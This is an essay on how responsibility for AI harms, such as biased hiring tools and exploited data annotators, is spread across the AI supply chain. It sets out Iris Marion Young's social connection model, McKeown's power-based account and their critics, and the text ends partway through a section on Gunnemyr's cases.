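# Structural responsibility for harms across the AI supply chain

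## The AI supply chain and why responsibility is hard to assign in it

An AI supply chain is the network of organisations and people that contribute to building, supplying and using an AI system. Few AI products come from a single firm. A company that wants software to sort job applications usually takes a general model that another company has trained, adapts it or pays someone to adapt it, and runs it on a third company's computers. Before any of this, people labelled and rated the data the model learned from. When the product or the process of making it harms someone, it is often unclear which of these parties should do something about it.

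Responsibility is hardest to assign when nobody broke a rule. Philosophers use the term structural injustice for cases where many actors, most of them following accepted rules, together produce the systematic domination or deprivation of a group. Some of the harms of AI fit this description. Writers on the question base responsibility on four grounds: participation in the chain, power over it, liability for a particular harm, and due diligence, a continuing duty to look for and deal with harms linked to one's business.

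### Who supplies what to whom

Data workers label, rate, write or moderate the material that models learn from, often for a contractor that resells the results. *Understanding accountability in algorithmic supply chains* (Cobbe, Veale and Singh, 2023) notes that AI firms often send this work to low-paid and insecure workers in the Global South, through companies such as Sama or through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks. Compute providers rent out the chips and data centres used to train and run models. Developers train general models that others build on, and fine-tuners train those models further for a narrower use. Deployers use the finished system on or for other people. *Recourse, Repair, Reparation, & Prevention* (Hopkins, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) adds intermediaries that sell tools for monitoring or data processing, and users, whose demand influences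 what everyone else offers.

The AI supply chain is really a network, since goods flow in both directions and one firm can hold several roles. *The Economics of AI Supply Chain Regulation* (2026) describes fine-tuning as joint production, in which the developer supplies the base model and the computing power for the extra training, while the fine-tuner brings specialist data and knowledge of the field. Providers can also use the data that customers send them to improve their models, which makes those customers suppliers too. OpenAI does research, sells access to its models and runs its own chatbot. Some cloud companies rent computers to developers and also train models that compete with those developers' models.

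In a hypothetical example, an employer that receives thousands of job applications a year buys a tool to rank them. Such a tool involves every role in the AI supply chain, and *No One to Blame* (Nguyen, Späthe and colleagues, 2026) names recruitment as one of the highly sensitive uses of AI.

| Actor | What it contributes to the hiring tool | Whom it deals with directly |
|---|---|---|
| Annotation contractor | Hires data workers to rate the model's answers and label harmful text | Data workers, developer |
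| Compute provider | Rents out the chips on which the model trains and runs | Developer |
| Developer | Trains the general language model | Contractor, compute provider, fine-tuner |
| Fine-tuner | Trains the model further on old applications and hiring decisions | Developer, employer |
| Employer (the deployer) | Ranks applicants and interviews only those near the top | Fine-tuner, applicants |

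Two harms result. The data workers earn low piece rates on short contracts and read disturbing text all day without support. The tool also ranks qualified people with career gaps too low, so the employer unfairly rejects applicants who stopped work to care for a child or a parent. The old hiring decisions, the associations in the general model and the employer's strict cut-off may each have contributed to these rejections. In this example, every firm also honored its contracts and followed standard practice in its industry.

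### A map of the network

Real chains are much larger than this one. *Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (Cen, Gailmard and colleagues, November 2026) maps the organisations involved. It defines one organisation as upstream of another if the first provides inputs that materially enable the second's AI-related activities. The second is then downstream of the first. These terms describe positions in a single relationship, and they stop making sense when relationships form a loop. For example, Microsoft has invested more than $13 billion in OpenAI, and OpenAI has committed to buying a further $250 billion of Microsoft's cloud services.

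Cen and colleagues searched Google for news of deals and partnerships involving 36 large model developers, month by month from November 2022 to October 2026. They then used a language model to extract every relationship between two parties that a page described. The resulting dataset covers more than 13,000 documents and about 9,700 actors, or 4,520 after they filtered the data and dropped rarely mentioned names. Of the 50 relationships they checked by hand, 45 were right in every field, one had the wrong status, and four had sources that could no longer be checked. The extraction therefore seems sound, and the larger concern is coverage.

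Google has the most links on the map (1,345), followed by NVIDIA, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic. A ranking by how far upstream each organisation sits as a supplier instead puts the chip manufacturer TSMC first, with other chip and data-centre firms close behind and US government agencies and companies such as Uber near the bottom. The best-connected tenth of companies accounts for about 80% of all links. In computing and hardware, links are as concentrated as if about 18 firms shared them equally, although 740 firms appear there. For models, the equivalent figure is about 28 firms out of 1,204.

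To find chokepoints, Cen and colleagues sorted the network into clusters of organisations that share many neighbours, then counted each organisation's neighbours in other clusters. In computing, NVIDIA has the most, with 165, followed by AMD with 48. If NVIDIA failed or refused to sell, the effects would spread widely.

The search pushed the fifteen best-connected organisations up these rankings, because all of them were among its 36 starting points. It started from NVIDIA, for example, but not from AMD. The map also counts reported relationships rather than money, though Cen and colleagues expect that revenue figures would show more concentration. Their measures only partly support their conclusion that concentration is rising. The top tenth's share has drifted upwards, but so has the equivalent number of equal-sized firms, which would suggest less concentration. It is safe to say that a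 few firms sit at the centre of many chains, but their exact order is much less certain.

The map's gaps matter more than its rankings for questions of responsibility. The map relies on public documents in English, so it omits private deals, and about four fifths of its links (counted month by month) appear in only one document each. Because it records organisations rather than individuals, it leaves out data workers, and it includes a contractor only if somebody wrote about it. In the hiring example, the map would probably include the developer and the compute provider, and perhaps the fine-tuner, but neither of the two groups that were harmed. A link also shows only that two firms did business, not that one of them contributed to a harm.

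### How responsibility scatters

Responsibility is hard to assign partly because of how engineers divide their work. Software comes in modules, each of which hides its inner workings so that one team can use another's code without understanding it. For *Dislocated Accountabilities in the AI Supply Chain*, Widder and Nafus (2022) interviewed 27 AI engineers from companies, universities and open-source projects on four continents, and found that many applied the same division to the consequences of their work. They readily acknowledged that AI could do harm, but did not think that the questions in their firms' ethics guidelines were theirs to answer, or that they had the power to act on the answers.

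At each point in the supply chain, the engineers Widder and Nafus spoke to placed responsibility one link further along or one link back, though their reasons differed. Near the top, one compared himself to the maker of a pipe-making machine that a buyer had used to make gun barrels. He said that the gun was not his work and that he could not see how to prevent the harm. Further down, an engineer who built translation demonstrations from open-source parts said he was not fully responsible for those parts, and that final responsibility lay with the client who would deploy the service. Near the bottom, the technical lead of a virtual-reality firm with defence customers was relieved that programme managers stood between him and the users.

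Employers reinforced the habit. One engineer was given no working hours for such questions, and some teams handed the ethics paperwork to contractors. But the separation was never complete. One firm cancelled a contract after the press reported what the customer was doing with the firm's software. Another engineer watched the training videos for a system that would track garment workers, who were at their machines from six in the morning until nine at night. Her team neglected the project until the client gave up.

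The 27 interviews can show how engineers reason about their duties but not how much harm results, and they took place before the release of ChatGPT. *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (Deng, Balayn and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 161 studies of practitioners published up to August 2025 and found that awareness has grown and the work has become more professional and routine. However, many practitioners still lack training and support from their organisations, and the available tools still fit poorly with particular applications and stages of development. Fewer engineers may say "not my job" now than in 2022, but the division of labour that led them to say it remains.

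Even a conscientious engineer faces a second obstacle, which Cobbe and colleagues call the accountability horizon. This is the point in the chain beyond which an actor cannot see. A firm generally knows its direct partners and perhaps their partners, but it may not know who is involved beyond that. In the hiring example, the employer knows the fine-tuner and may know which developer's model the tool uses, but it has probably never heard of the annotation contractor.

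The horizon also limits what firms know about the partners they can name. A developer with thousands of customers does not know every use of its model, and a deployer rarely has access to the model or details of its training and testing. Assessing risk requires both kinds of knowledge, so Cobbe and colleagues conclude that in many cases no actor can do it reliably. Checking customers' identity and purpose would help, but such checks reach only a step or two along the supply chain.

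Fuller disclosure would only partly solve this. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) distinguishes three reasons why the final user of a system may not know of a risk that arose upstream. A supplier may keep what it knows confidential, it may not realise that it created a risk, or the risk may come from the interaction of several firms' technologies and appear only once the system is in use. Disclosure rules can deal with the first reason but do little about the other two, because nobody yet has the information to disclose. If the unfair rejections arise only when the general model, the old hiring decisions and the employer's cut-off are combined, the developer could publish everything it knows and the employer would still have no warning.

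This ignorance is also convenient, which leads to the third obstacle, mutual blame. Hopkins and colleagues describe a "nobody's fault" environment in which a downstream firm blames a change in the upstream model and the upstream firm blames how its customer built the model into a product. In their hypothetical health care example, a company updates a speech-to-text model that hospitals use to transcribe doctors' notes. The new version is better overall but worse at a few medical terms when doctors with certain accents say them. The errors enter patient records, and a second company's model, which reads those records to predict sepsis (a life-threatening reaction to infection), begins to underestimate some patients' risk. Doctors respond too slowly, and several hospitals drop the sepsis model. Its maker may not even know that the speech-to-text company exists.

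Each company in this example has a plausible defence, and the patient can go from one support desk to the next without getting the problem resolved. Hopkins and colleagues drew on published scholarship and information about real firms, not interviews, so their analysis explains how companies can pass blame around but doesn't measure how often they do. Whether anyone can trace such an error to its source in practice also needs to be measured. Still, companies have a clear incentive to pass blame along. Cobbe and colleagues observe that AI providers write service agreements that let them change or withdraw a service at will and that disclaim legal responsibility for what happens through its use. Small customers generally have to accept these standard terms.

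### Two questions in one word

So far "responsible" has had two meanings. Backward-looking responsibility means having to answer for a harm that has already happened. Nguyen and colleagues use the political scientist Mark Bovens's definition of accountability, under which an actor has to explain and justify its conduct to a forum, such as a regulator, that can pass judgment and may impose consequences. This requires conduct that can be attributed to an actor. Forward-looking responsibility is a duty to act now to bring about a better state of affairs, whether or not one is to blame for the present one.

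The four kinds of redress that Hopkins and colleagues distinguish show how far the two can come apart. Reparation, meaning compensation, looks back and needs a party who owes it. Prevention looks forward. Between them are recourse, which stops a harm, and repair, which corrects it, and here the party best able to act may have done nothing wrong. A hospital can switch off the sepsis model before anyone knows why it failed. To win compensation it would have to show whose failure it was. (Switching to a competitor's model may not even stop the harm, if the competitor relies on the same transcripts.)

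Proposals for dividing responsibility often mix the two questions. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* would allocate responsibility by each actor's contribution, knowledge, control and capacity to prevent harm. Contribution is mostly about the past, while capacity to prevent harm is about the future, so the firm that contributed most can be different from the one best able to prevent further harm. In the hiring example, the fine-tuner may have contributed most to the unfair rejections, while the employer could end them now by reading the applications itself. In the data workers' case, the contractor sets the piece rates, but the developer could pay more for the work and insist that the money reach the workers.

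The obstacles are a bigger problem for the backward-looking question of who caused a harm. A firm that cannot see the whole chain may be unable to answer it but still know what it could change, and it can take some steps without first settling who is to blame. One engineer Widder and Nafus interviewed was on a team that had removed parts of its own software to make it harder for customers to turn a face detection tool into a face recognition tool. A determined customer could still do it with more work. Widder and Nafus also suggest that firms should routinely ask their suppliers whether data labellers were paid an appropriate wage, as buyers of physical goods commonly do.

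Nguyen and colleagues make a stronger claim about blame. Drawing on 15 earlier papers and interviews with 27 AI professionals, they argue that some arrangements of people, institutions and AI systems leave nobody who could properly be held to account, and that accountability becomes possible only if the arrangement changes. Their argument is mainly conceptual. If it is right for some supply chains, the forward-looking question has to come first in those chains, because somebody must change the arrangement before anyone can answer for its results. But a duty that does not depend on fault can be as hard to assign as blame. For example, each of the five firms behind the hiring tool could agree that something should change but wait for the other four to begin.

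## Shared responsibility through taking part in unjust structures

The political philosopher Iris Marion Young developed the best-known account of a duty that does not depend on fault. Under her social connection model, everyone whose actions contribute to an unjust structure shares a duty to change it. Young (2005) set out the argument briefly in *Responsibility and Global Justice*, and the longer version of the essay (Young, 2006) began to add guidance on how people should decide what to do. Young died in 2006, and her unfinished book *Responsibility for Justice* came out in 2011. Risse (2011) noticed in a review that the book mentions the financial collapse of 2008, so someone must have edited it after her death, and readers cannot tell how heavily. The essay and the book make the same central argument.

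Young's main example is the clothing industry, whose long chains of contractors resemble those behind AI products.

### The garment industry

In the years before Young wrote, campaigners against sweatshops had asked universities, city governments and shoppers to take responsibility for conditions in distant clothing factories. Some agreed; in April 2003, for example, Milwaukee's city council voted unanimously to buy staff clothing only from manufacturers that met certain labour standards. Others found the demand absurd, saying that they had nothing to do with the factories and that the owners and managers were to blame. Young thought that the campaigners were right but that the usual idea of responsibility could not explain why.

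Most of the workers Young describes are women and girls, often as young as 13 or 14. In peak season they work 10 to 16 hours a day, frequently for less than the legal minimum wage, and those who try to organise risk threats, dismissal or beatings. Many firms stand between them and the shopper. The American retailer J.C. Penney, for instance, bought finished clothes from an American importer. The importer passed the retailer's specifications to an exporter in the Philippines. The exporter hired a local contractor, who divided the work among many factories, and some of it went to people sewing at home. J.C. Penney had more than 2,000 suppliers in over 80 countries, and retailers like it often had no legal responsibility for what firms further down the chain did.

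Wages often came to less than 6% of the retail price. A factory owner who wanted to pay more could say, with some truth, that he was barely solvent and would lose the order to a competitor. Governments of poorer countries could say much the same, since they competed for investment by offering low taxes and light regulation. An annotation contractor that bids against others for a developer's business can give the same excuse.

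Young concludes that the garment workers suffer a structural injustice in addition to any crimes their bosses commit. She means that the same social processes threaten to deprive some people of the means to develop and use their abilities while giving others power over them or access to abundant resources. Every social structure limits what people can do, so the injustice lies in the unfair distribution of those limits rather than in the limits themselves.

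Her book adds an invented case set in the United States. Sandy, a low-paid single mother, has to leave her flat when a property developer buys the building. She cannot afford anything near her job, so she buys a car and finds a flat 45 minutes away, but the landlord wants three months' rent in advance. She has spent her savings on the car and now faces homelessness, although nobody has treated her badly. Barry and Ferracioli, in *Young on Responsibility and Structural Injustice*, think that the example excuses too many people. Politicians decided how much social housing to build and whether investors could leave flats empty, and they are responsible for choosing badly. The same doubt applies to the hiring tool. Somebody may have written a bad rule even if nobody broke one, and it is worth looking for that person before calling a harm structural.

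In Young's view, taking part in such a structure creates a duty because duties of justice come from social connection. She finds it arbitrary to limit these duties to fellow citizens, as some philosophers do, because people trade and cooperate across borders and rightly expect fair terms when they do. She also rejects the view that everyone has identical duties to all human beings, because it leaves no room for special relationships. She draws on the philosopher Onora O'Neill, who argued that people act on the assumption that others, often far away, will do certain things, and that by relying on them they take on commitments to them. A retailer ordering shirts assumes that someone will sew them, and a developer scheduling a training run assumes just as firmly that someone will label the data.

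### Five contrasts with liability

The liability model, as Young calls it, is the ordinary model of responsibility in law and everyday morality. It holds a person or firm responsible for a harm if they caused it, acted voluntarily and knew enough about the situation. Strict liability drops the requirement of fault. Young keeps this model. She writes that factory owners who break labour law deserve punishment and that governments that fail to enforce it deserve blame. She adds the social connection model to cover what liability leaves out, and explains it through five contrasts between the two.

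Young argues that when a court holds one party liable, it separates that party from everyone else and implies that the others are not responsible. On her social connection model, hired thugs who beat garment workers can be guilty of a crime without this clearing the brands that sell the clothes or the people who buy them. Barry and Ferracioli answer that liability need not clear anyone either. If an owner keeps a factory dangerous partly because the companies that buy from it insist on lower prices and faster delivery, the owner and the companies can all be liable. They also reject the test of causation that Young attributes to the liability model, under which someone causes a harm only if it would have been absent or smaller without her act. If two people each light a fire big enough to burn down a house, and the fires merge, neither counts as a cause under this test, yet the law holds both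 liable. These objections are sound, but Young still has a narrower point. Liability can reach several parties, but someone has to show what each of them did, which is often impossible in a structure with thousands of contributors.

The liability model also treats a harm as a departure from normal conditions, and compensation aims to put the victim back where she would otherwise have been. Young wants to judge the normal conditions themselves. In the clothing trade, these include the pressure of fashion seasons, spending more on advertising than on workers' pay and safety, and unemployment so high that even the worst job has several applicants. Of the five contrasts, this one matters most for the hiring example, in which every firm followed standard practice. Someone applying the liability model would naturally ask whether the contractor paid the data workers less than the industry norm,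 while Young would ask whether that norm is acceptable.

Young looks mainly to the future because sweatshop conditions continue until somebody intervenes, whereas an oil spill is a finished event that a court can make someone pay for. She accepts that liability is also partly forward-looking, since punishment deters, so the difference is one of emphasis. It still changes what people demand. The campaigners rarely called for the closure of a bad factory, because two more would probably open elsewhere. By the same reasoning, forcing the employer in the example to scrap its tool would achieve little if the next tool on the market had been trained on similar hiring decisions.

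The duty is also shared, in a sense that Young takes from the philosopher Larry May. Everyone who contributed to an outcome bears responsibility personally but only in part, because nobody produced the outcome alone and nobody can separate one contribution from the rest. This differs from collective responsibility, which a corporation can bear without any particular employee bearing it. Widder and Nafus found that AI engineers habitually pass responsibility to the next link in the supply chain. Shared responsibility rules this out, because the engineers remain responsible even though the next link may well be responsible too.

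Finally, people can discharge the duty only by acting with others. A single shopper who refuses to buy sweatshop clothes does not change conditions in the factories. What she can do is persuade other people that the conditions are unacceptable, organise with them and press for new rules, through the state or by other means. Young calls this political responsibility. It extends to the workers themselves, who have the strongest interest in change and useful knowledge of the conditions, though they may need outside support where employers suppress unions. (Critics dispute whether this asks too much of victims.)

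For the five firms behind the hiring tool, this last contrast means that a firm that waits for the other four to act is already failing in its duty. A developer that fears losing business to cheaper rivals can still campaign for a legal minimum that binds those rivals too. Young notes that this is the usual argument for labour standards, which let an employer who wants to treat workers decently do so without fearing that a less scrupulous one will undersell it.

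### Who bears the duty and what it asks of them

Gunnemyr (2020), in *Why the Social Connection Model Fails*, divides Young's model into two principles. Under the Limiting Principle, an agent shares a forward-looking responsibility to challenge an unjust structural process if and only if it participates in that process. The Allocative Principle determines, roughly, what each participant should do, based on the power, privilege, interest and collective ability that come with its position in the process. Under the model, a nearly powerless participant therefore has a duty, but a powerful firm that takes no part in the process does not, however much good it could do.

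*Artificial Intelligence in a Structurally Unjust Society* (Lin and Chen, 2022) explains the four considerations in the Allocative Principle, which are Young's guides to action. Power is the capacity to shape the structure, and those who have it should use it to do so. Privilege means benefiting from the present arrangement, which gives people resources they can use to change it. Interest is a stake in change, and it is strongest among the people the structure oppresses, who can also contribute their knowledge of how it works. Collective ability is membership of a group that can already influence the process, such as a trade union or an association of shareholders.

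Young needed such guides because most people take part in many unjust structures at once and cannot work on all of them. The duty also leaves them a good deal of choice. Gunnemyr compares it to the responsibility of a parent, who must see that a child learns to swim but can largely decide how and when. The duty requires people to make the structure less likely to produce injustice, but not to compensate those who have already suffered. In the hiring example, the firms would have to change how they build and use such tools under the model, but a rejected applicant who wanted damages would have to rely on liability.

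It is less clear who is not a participant. Young counts shoppers, clothing companies and their shareholders as participants in the garment industry. Gunnemyr asks whether a public employee whose salary comes partly from taxes on that industry also participates, and whether a shareholder still does after selling her shares. AI raises similar questions, such as whether an office worker participates when a routine update adds a language model to her word processor. Martha Nussbaum, who wrote the foreword to Young's book, read the model more narrowly, so that agents have a duty to help improve a process only if they are causally involved in it and in a position to help. Gunnemyr thinks this overlooks passages in which Young treats participation as enough. He argues that participation is neither necessary nor sufficient for the duty, and that bystanders who are able to help can have it too.

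### Whether a duty without blame has any force

Young left blame out partly for practical reasons. She observed that people who feel accused become defensive, and either blame someone else or plead that they had no choice. Both responses are easy in a structural injustice, because others did contribute and the constraints are real. The "nobody's fault" disputes between AI firms that Hopkins and colleagues describe fit this pattern well. Young hoped that people would take up a duty more readily if it came without an accusation.

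Barry and Ferracioli doubt that avoiding the language of blame is good strategy. In their view, the campaign against sweatshops succeeded partly because it blamed large companies such as Nike, and shoppers easily understood that blame. They suggest that sweatshops and access to medicines attract more attention than severe poverty partly because campaigners can point to identifiable companies. Neither side offers systematic evidence, and the two claims are compatible, since blame may mobilise the public even if the accused react badly to it, which was Young's main worry.

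Other critics, including Nussbaum, dispute Young's claim that political responsibility does not concern blame. Barry and Ferracioli argue that a duty without blame leads to three bad results. Suppose that a firm could cheaply improve working conditions but does nothing for twenty years. If responsibility only looks forward, the firm then owes no more than it did at the start, despite the suffering it allowed. They find this inconsistent with the weighty reasons the firm had to act. They also find it unfair, because a country that wasted its money on its military could say that a more prudent country, which now has more to spend, should pay a larger share of the cost of improving conditions for workers. Finally, they argue that it creates a bad incentive, since agents have a reason to wait if waiting doesn't add to what they owe.

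A person can owe something without being to blame. In *AI and Structural Injustice*, Himmelreich and Lim give the example of someone who accidentally spills water on another person's laptop. The accident is nobody's fault, but the person who spilled the water still has to pay for the repair. They call this substantive responsibility, which concerns what a person is required to do, and distinguish it from attributive responsibility, which concerns praise and blame. However, the example is closer to strict liability than to Young's model, because everyone knows who spilled the water. It also does not answer Barry and Ferracioli, who ask what happens when the person refuses to pay.

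A better reply is that people can be to blame for neglecting a duty even if they did nothing wrong to acquire it. Parents, for example, do wrong if they ignore their duties, though these did not arise from wrongdoing. Kasirzadeh (2022) gives this reply in *Algorithmic Fairness and Structural Injustice*, writing that we sometimes rightly blame people who fail to take forward-looking responsibilities seriously, although blame is not the purpose of assigning them. Barry and Ferracioli anticipate this reply and say that it would bring Young's view much closer to the liability model.

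The reply works, and it concedes less than they suggest. Blame for neglect concerns what a firm itself failed to do. Establishing it doesn't require tracing a particular data worker's low pay to a particular developer's order, as holding the developer liable for the low pay itself would. But because the duty is shared and leaves so much to choice, it is hard to say when someone has neglected it. A company that never asked how its data workers were paid clearly has, but a company that funded one pilot project and then lost interest is a harder case. Past neglect is also not among Young's four guides, so meeting the objection about fairness would mean adding it as a fifth.

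### The model applied to AI

Writers who apply Young's model to AI agree that the duty reaches beyond the engineers who write the code, but they disagree about how far. Kasirzadeh extends it least far beyond the company. She criticizes the technical work on unfair algorithms, much of which relies on fairness metrics, or numerical tests of whether a system treats different groups alike. These tests can conflict. For example, ProPublica found that among Florida defendants who did not reoffend, a tool for predicting reoffending had labelled Black defendants high-risk about twice as often as white ones. The tool's defenders replied that any given score corresponded to about the same rate of reoffending in both groups.

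Kasirzadeh objects that fairness metrics of this kind measure only how benefits and burdens are distributed, not the processes that produce the injustice. In her invented example, a technology giant helps drive up housing costs in a growing city, and Mandy, a low-paid single mother, receives an eviction notice. Public pressure leads the company to offer low-interest loans through an algorithm that satisfies a fairness metric, and Mandy gets the maximum amount. She will probably still sink into debt, because rents are as high as before.

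The duty in this case falls on the company, its employees, and the owners and designers of the algorithm. Those who choose the metric should check whether it contributes to the wider injustice, and powerful corporations should use their influence to reduce that injustice. A computer scientist also has duties as a citizen that go beyond her technical task. The example is good evidence that a fair algorithm can fail to address the wider injustice. It is a weaker example of injustice without culprits, because a single very powerful company did much of the damage.

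*Infrastructural justice for responsible software engineering* (Robinson, Buckley and colleagues, 2024) extends the duty to everyone involved in developing software, including its users and people who never use it but are affected by it. The paper combines Young's model with the work of Star and Ruhleder, who argued that infrastructure means different things to different groups. The internet, for example, does not support communication for a blind person who lacks a voice or braille system. Robinson and colleagues use the term "infrastructural injustice" to direct engineers' attention to harms caused by their industry's ordinary norms and working practices.

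One of these norms is that an engineer's responsibility ends with the assigned task. Robinson and colleagues retell the case of an engineer who wrote a program to raise and lower an X-ray device above a table. A technician later set the device to table height, and it crushed a patient. The program worked as designed, but nobody had asked for the safety features that would have prevented the accident.

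Robinson and colleagues then apply their approach to an open-source community that develops software for deepfakes, which are realistic fake images or recordings of real people. Liability is hard to assign in such a project because anyone can copy and alter the code, and there may be no company behind it. They ask engineers to question the norms they work by and look for "leverage points" where they can change practice, with Young's four guides to help them. Taken literally, their list of duty-bearers would also include the people whose faces appear in the fakes, which is hard to accept unless those people are asked to do very little.

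Lin and Chen argue that nearly everyone in society shares responsibility for AI bias, from chief executives and engineers to governments and ordinary people. They define AI bias as a structural injustice in which AI systems interact with other social factors and make existing inequalities worse. In medicine, this injustice can begin before anyone writes code. Cystic fibrosis, which in the United States mostly affects white people, receives 3.4 times as much research funding per patient as sickle cell anaemia, a disease of similar severity that mostly affects Black people. Developers also need large collections of digital health records, which rich countries are more likely to have. As a result, developers tend to work on the problems of people whom medicine already serves better, even if no engineer is prejudiced.

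On this view, people contribute to the structure when they use AI services, and also when they let others decide how AI develops. But Lin and Chen's advice is much more specific for some people than for others. They divide the development of a medical AI system into four stages and recommend steps for each:

- When choosing a problem, involve marginalised groups in the decision and look at which groups already receive the resources.
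- When preparing data, check that the data represent those groups and that the labels do not reproduce existing inequalities.
- When building and testing the model, let a range of affected people help to decide what counts as good performance.
- When putting it to use, compare the patients it was designed for with those it will serve, and keep checking its real effects.

Most of these steps are open only to developers, funders and the institutions that use the system. Citizens can only raise concerns and join with others. If nearly everyone has the duty but only a few can do most of what it requires, then who takes part does little to determine who should do what. That depends almost entirely on how the four guides are used to divide the work.

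Himmelreich and Lim likewise give some responsibility to every individual and organisation. They reject the view that only states have to correct injustice, because large technology companies and billionaires also shape AI. Their main example is an algorithm that hospitals used to select patients for extra care. It predicted medical spending equally well for Black and white patients. But the health system spends less on Black patients than on equally ill white patients, so the algorithm underestimated how much care Black patients needed. Likely causes of the lower spending include doctors' stereotypes, distance from hospitals and distrust of the medical system.

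Himmelreich and Lim ask people to find and correct their own actions that may have generated injustice, even blamelessly. They also ask people to consider what changes could prevent future disadvantage, including disadvantage they did not contribute to. This goes further than Young, who makes responsibility depend on participation. They think burdens vary with an agent's contribution and power, and that some agents may also be to blame. Their example also suggests that not every remedy for a structural problem has to be collective. The algorithm's developers could, on their own, have looked for a more direct measure of illness than spending, whereas closing the gap in care itself would take many people and institutions.

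*Shared Responsibility for the Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Buddeberg, 2026) extends responsibility to the most people, because it adds a second source for the duty. The philosopher Karl-Otto Apel argued that all human beings, simply as members of a community that communicates and gives reasons, share responsibility for discovering, discussing and solving problems. This co-responsibility comes before anyone's particular job or role, and it includes making sure that somebody takes on each task. Buddeberg finds Young's account less abstract and more openly political than Apel's. She combines the two and asks everyone, including users, citizens and exploited data workers, to expose injustices in how AI is made and used, to question the norms that govern it, and to act together against the injustices they find. Those norms include laws such as the European Union's AI Act,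 which tries both to protect fundamental rights and to promote innovation. Buddeberg thinks that the public has to keep debating how to weigh these two aims.

She also makes the comparison with sweatshops explicit, drawing on *Feeding the Machine*, a 2024 book by James Muldoon, Mark Graham and Callum Cant based on years of field research. Many of the data annotators they describe, particularly in East Africa and South-East Asia, work very long hours on short contracts, under constant surveillance and for pay at or below subsistence level. But Buddeberg also points to differences that make collective action harder. Few users of AI know how much human labour goes into it, and the companies deliberately hide this. Most shoppers in rich countries could do without another cheap shirt, whereas AI has become almost impossible to avoid. The largest AI companies are also richer than other multinationals,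 and some of them run the platforms on which much public debate takes place.

That is awkward for a theory in which people do their duty largely through public debate. Buddeberg concedes that the outlook is poor, and notes that governments tend to scale back even measures against better-known supply-chain injustices, arguing that local firms must stay competitive. But she argues that the duty exists because the imbalance of power is unjust, whatever the chance of success, and that collective action can at least help keep the injustice from growing. Under Apel's part of the theory, firms that wait for one another to act each share responsibility for seeing that the tasks are assigned. This does not settle who should take which task, and a data worker on a short contract is far less likely than the head of a large developer to get the others to discuss it.

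## Responsibility through the power to change the structure

The political theorist Maeve McKeown accepts much of Young's account but thinks it neglects power. Young asked powerful participants to do more than others but did not blame them for the injustice itself. McKeown considers a powerful actor morally responsible and blameworthy for a structural injustice if it could correct the injustice and fails to, or if it works to keep the injustice going. In her view, ordinary participants have only the political duty that Young described.

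### Three kinds of structural injustice

McKeown makes this argument in a chapter of *What Is Structural Injustice?* (Browne and McKeown, 2024) and at greater length in a book of the same year. She begins with the power that comes with social positions. A landlord rarely has to threaten a tenant, because the tenant knows he could evict her. He can evict her only because the courts, the police and the government would back him. Tenants can weaken his position by persuading some of these backers to withdraw support, or by organising, as workers do in a trade union. A developer has similar power over an annotation contractor. It does not need to demand low wages if the contractor knows a cheaper rival in another country would take the work.

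Structures like these discourage some choices, but they do not force anyone to act unjustly. A landlord, for example, could charge less than the market allows. Actors with more resources can more easily ignore the incentives and have a better chance of changing the rules. McKeown therefore classifies structural injustices by what such actors could foresee and remedy, and by what they intend.

| Kind of injustice | Can anyone foresee it? | Can anyone remedy it? | Do powerful actors intend it? | McKeown's example |
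|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pure | No | No | No | Climate change, possibly |
| Avoidable | Yes | Yes, but they fail to | Not necessarily | Lack of housing |
| Deliberate | Yes | Yes, but they fail to | Yes, because they benefit | Sweatshop labour |

McKeown calls the case of Sandy, the single mother facing homelessness in Young's example, avoidable. She cites evidence that in American housing courts, about 90% of landlords have a lawyer, but only about 10% of tenants do. A programme that gave poor families in the South Bronx legal help between 2005 and 2008 prevented eviction in 86% of cases. Governments can foresee evictions and know of ways to reduce them. She considers sweatshops worse because multinational companies lobby governments and set lax industry standards to keep labour cheap.

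This leaves the pure category almost empty, and McKeown doubts that anything belongs in it. Even climate change fits badly, since scientists have foreseen the harm for decades. In another chapter of Browne and McKeown's collection, the philosopher Jonathan Wolff agrees that powerful actors can create unjust structures on purpose, but thinks some harmful structures arise without anyone choosing them.

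The hiring tool could be a case of pure injustice, at least for a while, if the unfair rejections arise only from the combination of several firms' choices and nobody could have predicted them. Once a rejected applicant or a journalist shows the pattern, the employer can foresee next year's rejections and prevent them, so the injustice becomes avoidable. This gives firms a reason not to look for such patterns. The test avoids this problem only if "foreseeable" includes whatever a reasonable check would have revealed, and it should be read that way.

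### Why only the powerful are to blame

For McKeown, an agent can be morally responsible if it can grasp moral reasons and control its behaviour accordingly. It has an excuse if it acted inadvertently or under duress. Sharma (2025) applies McKeown's theory to AI in a master's thesis, *Moral Responsibility and AI Extractivism*, and gives the example of someone on a low income who buys cheap clothes for a job interview. The buyer does not intend to support sweatshops, cannot tell what difference one purchase makes, and has few other options.

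Large companies have no such excuse. A company keeps its identity when its staff change, and its procedures let people weigh moral reasons and act on their conclusions. McKeown recognises that competition and shareholders put pressure on companies but does not think this excuses them. She also worries that if companies could not be responsible, the burden would fall on individuals who can change very little.

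Ordinary people still have a political duty, and McKeown told The Irish Times (2024) that they need room to decide for themselves what it involves. She finds pity patronising and stressed solidarity instead, which depends on respect. She added that people can criticise someone for neglecting a responsibility without condemning that person's character. This distinction partly answers Barry and Ferracioli's complaint about the firm that does nothing for twenty years, because McKeown can blame the firm for those years while only criticising its customers.

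Not everyone accepts the line between the two groups. Gentile (2024), in *Structural injustice in contemporary political theory*, notes that the philosopher Andrea Sangiovanni also assigns moral responsibility to individuals when their actions together produce the injustice. The line is also hard to draw in a supply chain. McKeown treats power as relative, so an annotation contractor can be powerful in relation to its data workers but weak in relation to the developer. The contractor may therefore be to blame for its supervisors' conduct but not for a piece rate that the developer's budget largely determines.

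Bufacchi objects instead that McKeown says too little about what intention means in a deliberate structural injustice. Other critics ask whether an injustice that somebody maintains on purpose is still structural. McKeown replies that it can be both deliberate and structural. Clothing brands operate under competitive pressure and do not fully control their subcontractors, but they also lobby to shape the rules that produce this pressure. The reply is convincing, but it requires evidence of what a company actually did, because a company can profit from an injustice without acting to preserve it.

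### Capable outsiders and helpless participants

McKeown's main examples of powerful actors, such as clothing brands and landlords, all take part in the structures they could change. Gunnemyr thinks powerful actors need not take part in a structure to be able to change it, and supports this with a series of cases.

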